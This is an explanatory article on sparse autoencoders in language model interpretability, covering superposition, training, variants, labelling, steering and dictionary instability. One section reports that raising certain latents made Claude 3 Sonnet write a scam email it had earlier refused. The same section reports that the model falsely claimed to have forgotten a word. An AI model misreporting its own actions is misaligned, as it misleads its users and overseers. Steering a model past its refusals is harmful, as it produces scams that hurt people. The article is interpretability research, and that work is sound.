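# Sparse autoencoder features in language models: early claims and measured usefulness

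## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the model as a short list of active components, drawn from a large dictionary that it learns during training. Researchers hope that each component stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as legal language or a DNA sequence. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do from the computations inside them. It became prominent when *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) presented such components as a better unit of analysis than a model's own neurons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon trained dictionaries for much larger models. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the components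 are the units in which a model computes and whether they do any practical job better than simpler tools.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP, or feed-forward network, then processes each token separately through hidden units called neurons. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token, taken from either the residual stream or the neurons of an MLP.

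Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This makes a list of the neurons active on a token hard to interpret. Neurons still seem a more natural place to look for meaning than the coordinates of the residual stream, because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, since rotating the whole space, and the weights that read from it to match, would leave the model unchanged.

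*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the superposition hypothesis, on which sparse autoencoders are based. Under this hypothesis, a model stores each feature, or property of its input, as a direction in activation space, and it stores more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature shifts the readings for others a little. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all tokens. Few features then occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out small false readings.

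Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five, as a pentagon.

The experiment proves that superposition can arise in small networks on synthetic data, but Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons in a real network don't prove superposition, because they can arise in other ways. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which two features are stored along two perpendicular neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, although the directions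 are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe how next-token training can also produce polysemantic neurons. Suppose that four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and that one on–off neuron must represent them all. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Superposition in trained language models remains a disputed hypothesis.

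### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If a model does store features in superposition, then finding them means finding a set of directions such that every activation is roughly a sum of a few. Principal component analysis and similar classical methods return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which is too few. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit. Its encoder turns an activation x into a vector of latents z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

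z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The activation x has n numbers and z has m, where m is usually much larger than n. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction, and multiplying it by x measures how far the activation points that way. The bias b_enc shifts each result up or down. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output z_j is the strength of latent j, and most strengths are zero. Each column d_j of W_dec is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction, and b_dec is a constant that the decoder always adds. The columns form the dictionary. Strictly, a feature is the property that a researcher takes a latent to represent, but many papers use the word for the latent itself.

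Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the L1 norm of z, which is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The L1 norm stands in for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly because it changes in jumps. The network could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling every column of W_dec, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each column at one.

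The language model stays unchanged during training. Researchers run it on a large body of text, record its activations at one site, and fit the autoencoder's two matrices and two biases by gradient descent, without labels. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from an MLP with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents, or 32 per activation dimension, for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

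The dictionary needs more columns than the activation has dimensions because, under the hypothesis, there are more features than dimensions. With a dictionary this large, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum of columns, and requiring the sum to be sparse narrows the choice. More powerful methods exist for finding a sparse sum, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them because they might recover features that the model's own layers could not read. The encoder they used instead resembles an MLP layer and has similar power. The researcher chooses the dictionary size m, so a dictionary with a million latents is not evidence that the model has a million features.

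### An example in two dimensions

Suppose three features share a two-dimensional space, with unit-length directions d1, d2 and d3 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each latent measures the activation along its own direction. Every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero.

Suppose that only the first feature is present, with strength 2, so the activation is 2·d1. The readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The bias lowers them to 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and the ReLU leaves latents of (1.5, 0, 0). The correct latent is active, but the reconstruction, 1.5·d1, is a quarter too short. The L1 penalty causes this systematic underestimate, which is called shrinkage. With one active latent of strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 1, the minimum is at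 z = 1.5, where the loss is 1.75, compared with 2 at the exact value z = 2.

Now suppose that the first two features are present with strength 1, so the activation is d1 + d2. The first two readings each get 1 from their own feature and −0.5 from the other, so the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Adding the bias gives 0, 0 and −1.5, so all three latents are zero and the SAE detects neither feature. Without the bias, the latents would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is still only half the true strengths because of interference. If all three features are present equally, their directions cancel to zero. As Shi and colleagues note for the same geometry, no decoder could then distinguish the activation from one with no features present.

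These failures matter little if features are rare. If each of the three features is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, about 3 tokens in 100 have exactly one feature and about 3 in 10,000 have two or more.

### How the variants choose active latents

In the original design, the same number determines both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. A feature's reading is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias removes these false positives, but it also lowers every reading when the feature is present, as in the example.

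*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, describes an SAE whose encoder has two paths. One decides which latents are active, and the other estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, called the gate, so it no longer pulls the strength estimates down. An extra loss term penalizes poor reconstruction from the gate path's own outputs, which keeps the gate tied to features that are present. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, and human raters found the latents about as interpretable.

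*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a learned threshold. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and readings below it become zero. In the example, replacing the bias with a threshold of 0.6 turns 2·d1 into (2, 0, 0), which is exact. The input d1 + d2 still gives all zeros, because the threshold removes shrinkage but not interference. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly. A small change in a threshold usually leaves the loss on any single activation the same, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, so training estimates the slope of that average from the readings that fall in a narrow window around each threshold. Researchers must still try several values of λ to reach the sparsity they want.

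TopK SAEs remove the sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest latents for each token, set the rest to zero and train on squared error. Activations are no longer pulled towards zero, and the researcher can fix the number of active latents in advance. Large dictionaries can also have many dead latents, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. Their largest dictionary had 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations, and 7% of them were dead.

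TopK gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much the token's activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead selects latents across a whole batch. For 4,096 tokens and k = 32, training keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so a token's latents do not depend on the other tokens processed with it. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU but, except at the sparsest setting, damaged the model's predictions more. Later designs address other problems. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries to keep general latents from splitting, and transcoders learn to reproduce an MLP layer's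 output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

### Measures of sparsity and accuracy

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time.

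Explained variance gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more, whether or not the model's output depends on them. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an SAE used 593 latents around one high-variance direction that barely affected the output. Researchers therefore also run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its prediction loss rises. This loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next.

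Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss after setting the activation to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. This percentage can make a poor reconstruction look good, because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions. The largest dictionary of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

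All these accuracy figures tend to improve as more latents become active, so they are comparable only at a similar L0. They also don't measure whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one latent per activation, but would have no structure worth studying.

### Labelling latents and scoring the labels

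Training produces numbered directions without names. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, researchers leave most of the naming to another language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. They then asked it for a short description of what the excerpts share. They put the cost at $200 per million latents.

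The label depends on which excerpts are chosen. Excerpts with the strongest activations give specific labels that often fail on weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all strengths can give labels too vague to be informative. Some latents are also hard to label from excerpts because their pattern is in the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

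To score a label, researchers test how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active in fresh text. In simulation scoring, the model predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. In detection scoring, the model judges only whether an excerpt activates the latent at all. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the latent. A label that names the right word but misses the required context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Testing on excerpts where the latent is inactive helps expose such labels. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responded to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" still scored highly.

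Recent protocols are stricter. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different developers each write labels and test the other's labels on examples from every quarter of the activation range. The harder negative examples are texts in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. The scoring models also appear to be adequate judges. In the user study for *C²R* (2026), a method for training SAEs, GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time.

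A rule can score well on some fuzzing tests without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. Most of the activating excerpts had been cut so that the strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the label. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and found little sign that the language models had exploited the pattern. Labels do carry information. On excerpts cut at random, an open model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.194 when it had the right label and at 0.019 when it had the wrong one. But a high fuzzing score means little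 without the score of a rule that ignores the label on the same items.

### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a linear classifier that tests whether a concept chosen in advance can be read from a model's activations. Researchers train it directly on the activations with labelled examples, and it requires no dictionary. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model does not necessarily use it.

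Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction can be computed directly from the activations, for instance as the difference between their averages on two contrasting sets of prompts, or it can come from an SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the SAE edit as x + W_dec(z′ − z), which changes the latents from z to z′ and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

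## The first evidence that features had single meanings

The first evidence came from three papers published between September 2023 and May 2024. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a one-layer transformer. At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) independently reached similar results on small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

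This work suggested that people can interpret the latents, that the latents are the units in which the model computes, that a dictionary covers what the model represents, and that latents are useful for practical work such as checking whether a model is safe. These four claims are easy to confuse, but the researchers tested interpretability at length, the next two claims in part, and usefulness hardly at all.

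### Rating latents against neurons

Bricken and colleagues had one co-author rate latents and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which was which. For each one, the rater formed a hypothesis about its meaning from the text that activated it and the next tokens it made more likely. The rater then scored the hypothesis out of 14, with up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

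Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a person looks only at the text that activates them most. The researchers therefore divided the activation range of each latent and neuron into 11 equal intervals, sampled text from all of them and scored each interval separately. Across 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis.

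In automated simulation scoring on 540 tokens per unit, Claude's explanations also predicted activations better for latents than for neurons. When Claude used the explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures exclude latents that were never or very rarely active. Of the dictionary's 4,096 latents, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on less than one example in a million. The researchers report that almost none of the very rare latents were interpretable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that many of its latents were interpretable too. But more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same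 encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. The human scores also come from only one rater and one small model. Researchers who looked at neurons again in 2026 judged them much more favourably.

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used stronger comparisons than neurons alone, testing the latents against four other sets of directions: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and by independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for finding statistically independent signals. GPT-4 labelled 150 directions of each kind, and GPT-3.5 did the simulation scoring.

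The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the latents had almost no advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. The scores were also uneven. The first five latents in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Dictionaries with fewer latents than activation dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a good interpretability score is not evidence that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

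Templeton and colleagues had the larger Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and predict their activations. The latents were again more interpretable on average. The researchers also chose four latents with simple meanings and had Opus rate how well the text matched the label in about 1,000 activating examples of each. Text that activated a latent strongly matched its label well. The best known of the four is for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

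The Golden Gate Bridge latent also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most text that activates this one has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that very weak activations matter little because the largest ones have the most effect on the model. They also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, or how reliably a latent is active when its concept is present.

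Whether a latent has a single meaning therefore depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes several criteria researchers have used, including whether a unit activates on a coherent set of inputs, whether it reliably detects a concept, and whether it plays one causal role in the model. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The ratings of random latents mostly address the first of these, whether the inputs are coherent.

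### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues measured a few latents in more detail, most fully one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic characters occupy fixed blocks of Unicode, so a formula can estimate, without a rater, how likely a token is to belong to Arabic text.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its strength is above 5. The latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, on which a different latent is active. The correlation between the latent and the formula is 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

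No single neuron is equivalent to the Arabic latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The latent's direction is spread across many neurons, including 27 with a weight of at least 0.1.

To test the latent's effect, the researchers ran the model up to the MLP, subtracted the latent's contribution and ran the rest of the model. In the examples they give, this made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better only at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. They also held the latent at its maximum while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the output changed to match the latent's label.

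This is good evidence that one latent has one meaning and that the model uses it. However, the researchers call such examples cherry-picked. They chose Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of encoding data as text) because a formula can recognise them, and they point out that it would be hard to write such a formula for text about fantasy games.

### Whether latents describe the text or the model

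An SAE learns only from activations, which reflect the text as well as what the model does with it. A latent for Arabic script might therefore appear just because the training text contains Arabic, even if the rest of the model ignored that direction. Bricken and colleagues raised this objection themselves and answered it mainly by pointing to the latent's effect on the output. SAE training doesn't use the part of the model that comes after the activations, so it doesn't force a latent that is active on Arabic to make Arabic tokens more likely.

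The researchers also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model in which they had randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. But they inspected these latents informally, without the blind ratings they used for the trained model. Single-token latents are also easy to label, and they appeared even in a network that had learned nothing, so an obvious label alone is weak evidence about the model.

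Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a second model has the same latents. They trained another transformer from a different random starting point and found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. This result is a weaker answer to the objection about text, because both models learned from the same text.

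Cunningham and colleagues tested more directly whether the latents were connected to the model's computation. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents. Then they ran the original sentence and replaced its latents with the recorded ones, a few at a time, until the predictions approached those for the "Vanessa" version. This took fewer replacements, and smaller changes to the activations, than the same procedure with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over principal components. The latents therefore isolate this behaviour better than principal components do, but some other set of directions might isolate it better still.

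The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes a more basic objection, that researchers who rank latents by how easily people can explain the activating text assume the model's true units have single meanings. A model could store information in overlapping directions even if its units did not have single meanings, and then the most readable dictionary would not be the most faithful one. Bricken and colleagues wrote that "we take an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description, although they thought the agreement between their two models suggested that features exist beyond a single model.

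### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. To steer the model, they fixed one latent at a chosen strength on every token. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude, which became the most famous demonstration of the method.

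A latent for errors in code is a more demanding example, because its concept is abstract and the researchers could both raise and lower its activation. It is active on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they set its activation to three times its maximum on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to minus five times the maximum on code with a mistake, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake. Another latent is active on functions that add numbers. When they raised its activation on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

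Steering usually gave interesting results only at strengths outside the range that a latent reaches on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related latents are normally active together, and they changed only one. At around 100 times the latent's maximum, the output becomes nonsense. Steering outside the usual range shows that a direction can push the model towards a concept, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does at its usual strength.

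Switching latents off avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active latent to zero in turn. The five that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" were latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. These are the intermediate steps a person would expect. The California and Los Angeles latents had little effect when the prompt was about the team's biggest rival instead.

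A list of the most active latents would not have revealed the Lakers and California latents, which ranked 70th and 97th by strength. Only three of the ten strongest latents were among the ten with the largest effect. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the method found only latents tied to the input or the output, perhaps because the relevant steps happened in other layers.

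### How much of the model a dictionary covers

Cunningham and colleagues mention an ambition called enumerative safety, which is to guarantee that a model will not do anything dangerous, such as deceive its users, by listing all its features. This would require a complete dictionary. Bricken and colleagues described how much of the MLP their latents explained as "the question we're least able to answer". Their main dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the prediction loss, and their largest recovered 94.5%. They warned that explaining each further part of the loss would probably take more and more features. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40.

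The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were much larger but also incomplete. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, published soon afterwards, had a far smaller share of dead latents.

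Templeton and colleagues then checked the dictionary against concepts they knew the model had. They gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a corresponding latent in the largest dictionary.

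The researchers repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Concepts that appear more often in text were much more likely to have their own latent. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, or a little less than once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have the same chance. This is a serious limit for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

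A reconstruction can contain information that has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state could together identify New York City, but a person searching the dictionary for a single New York City latent would not find one. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

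### Safety-related latents and the question of usefulness

The latents related to harm drew the most attention. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, flattery, deception, seizing power and biological weapons. Raising the activation of several latents changed the model's behaviour. Raising the one for insecure code made the model write a program with a memory error, and raising one for scam emails made it write a scam email, which it had previously refused to do.

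In one case, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. A transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and when the researchers raised its activation to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They had not expected that latent to matter, and they see such surprises as an advantage of a method that needs no list of concepts in advance.

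They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from these latents. Ordinary training text includes many stories of betrayal, and representing lies is different from telling them. They wrote that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, considered this the central weakness. Casper had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May 2024, and judged after its release that three had come true. The paper identified latents relevant to safety, but did not use them to find and remove a harmful behaviour better than existing methods could. Casper thought Anthropic kept presenting selected demonstrations when it should have been beating other methods at practical tasks, and had begun to wonder whether the work served the company's image more than safety.

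Some replies defended the experiment on other grounds, arguing that whether SAEs would work on a large model was an important open question and that independent researchers could not have run the test. Another reader asked whether steering already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had picked behaviours that suited their latents, and that a fair test would choose the desired changes first and then compare SAEs with fine-tuning, other forms of steering and other ways of editing a model.

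Casper partly blamed Anthropic's publicity for a policy memo's claim that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem of AI. Others replied that the memo's writers were responsible, since Anthropic's researchers had been clear about what remained unsolved. Casper agreed that the researchers had been clear, but thought that broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding.

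The paper contained one small comparison with a simpler method. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues computed a direction from the activations, using the same positive and negative examples that had led them to a latent. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most, and steering with them usually failed, even where steering with the latent had worked. But the simpler method had only a handful of examples, whereas the SAE had already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. The result could be different with a proper labelled dataset, and the researchers wrote that "it remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice".

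## Feature splitting and feature absorption

The latents a dictionary learns depend on its size. In a small dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model, a single latent responded to base64 text. In a larger dictionary, three latents covered the same text: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII characters. This is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one.

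Bricken and colleagues described dictionaries of different sizes as different resolutions for looking at the same object, and did not regard splitting as a fault. On this view, a researcher could choose a coarse or a fine dictionary. They also conjectured that a large enough dictionary would reach a set of true features, which smaller dictionaries group together. Latents with similar behaviour in different dictionaries had similar decoder directions and formed clusters, which gave this idea some support.

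Some splits are as harmless as this view implies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect both can combine the two. To find such splits automatically, they trained a classifier on the latent that best predicts a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the concept. (F1 is 1 only for a classifier with no misses and no false alarms.) Sparser dictionaries split the letters more often.

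A larger dictionary does not reliably refine the features in a smaller one, and two dictionaries of the same size do not reliably contain the same features. Dictionary size therefore seems to be more than a matter of resolution.

### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set whose members do not break down into smaller parts. They tested completeness by stitching, their term for moving latents between dictionaries. Their main examples were eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

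Stitching means adding a latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one and measuring the reconstruction error again. A lower error means the latent added information that the small dictionary lacked, while a higher error means it duplicated information already there. The outcome depended largely on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the small dictionary tended to reduce the error, and more similar ones tended to increase it.

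By this cut-off, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The small dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on text where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rose on that text, but only half as much. A small dictionary therefore leaves some concepts out altogether, rather than just representing them all more coarsely.

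The remaining latents overlapped with latents in the small dictionary, and Leask and colleagues swapped them in for those latents. Some were ordinary splits, with one parent each. Others resembled several latents in the small dictionary, which splitting cannot explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity requirement favours the nine combinations even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

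A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, to test whether that SAE's latents are combinations of simpler ones. One meta-SAE learned to write each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four "meta-latents" from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE, so the larger SAE's latents are partly combinations of a smaller SAE's latents.

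The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is only partial. Even if the breakdown is readable, the model may still sometimes treat Einstein as a single unit. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed that set their initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both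 methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries trained on the Pythia model with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia model, each with a different seed, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

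Many of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other dictionary would not have found the Supreme Court latent or had any sign that anything was missing.

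Larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, although they would be expected to agree more if they were approaching a single set of true features. Longer training increased the agreement. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, and earlier researchers had reported over 90% agreement for smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2. This may help explain why Bricken and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty and only 4,096 latents, found fairly good matches between two models. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up activation space and should not be read as a complete list of the model's features.

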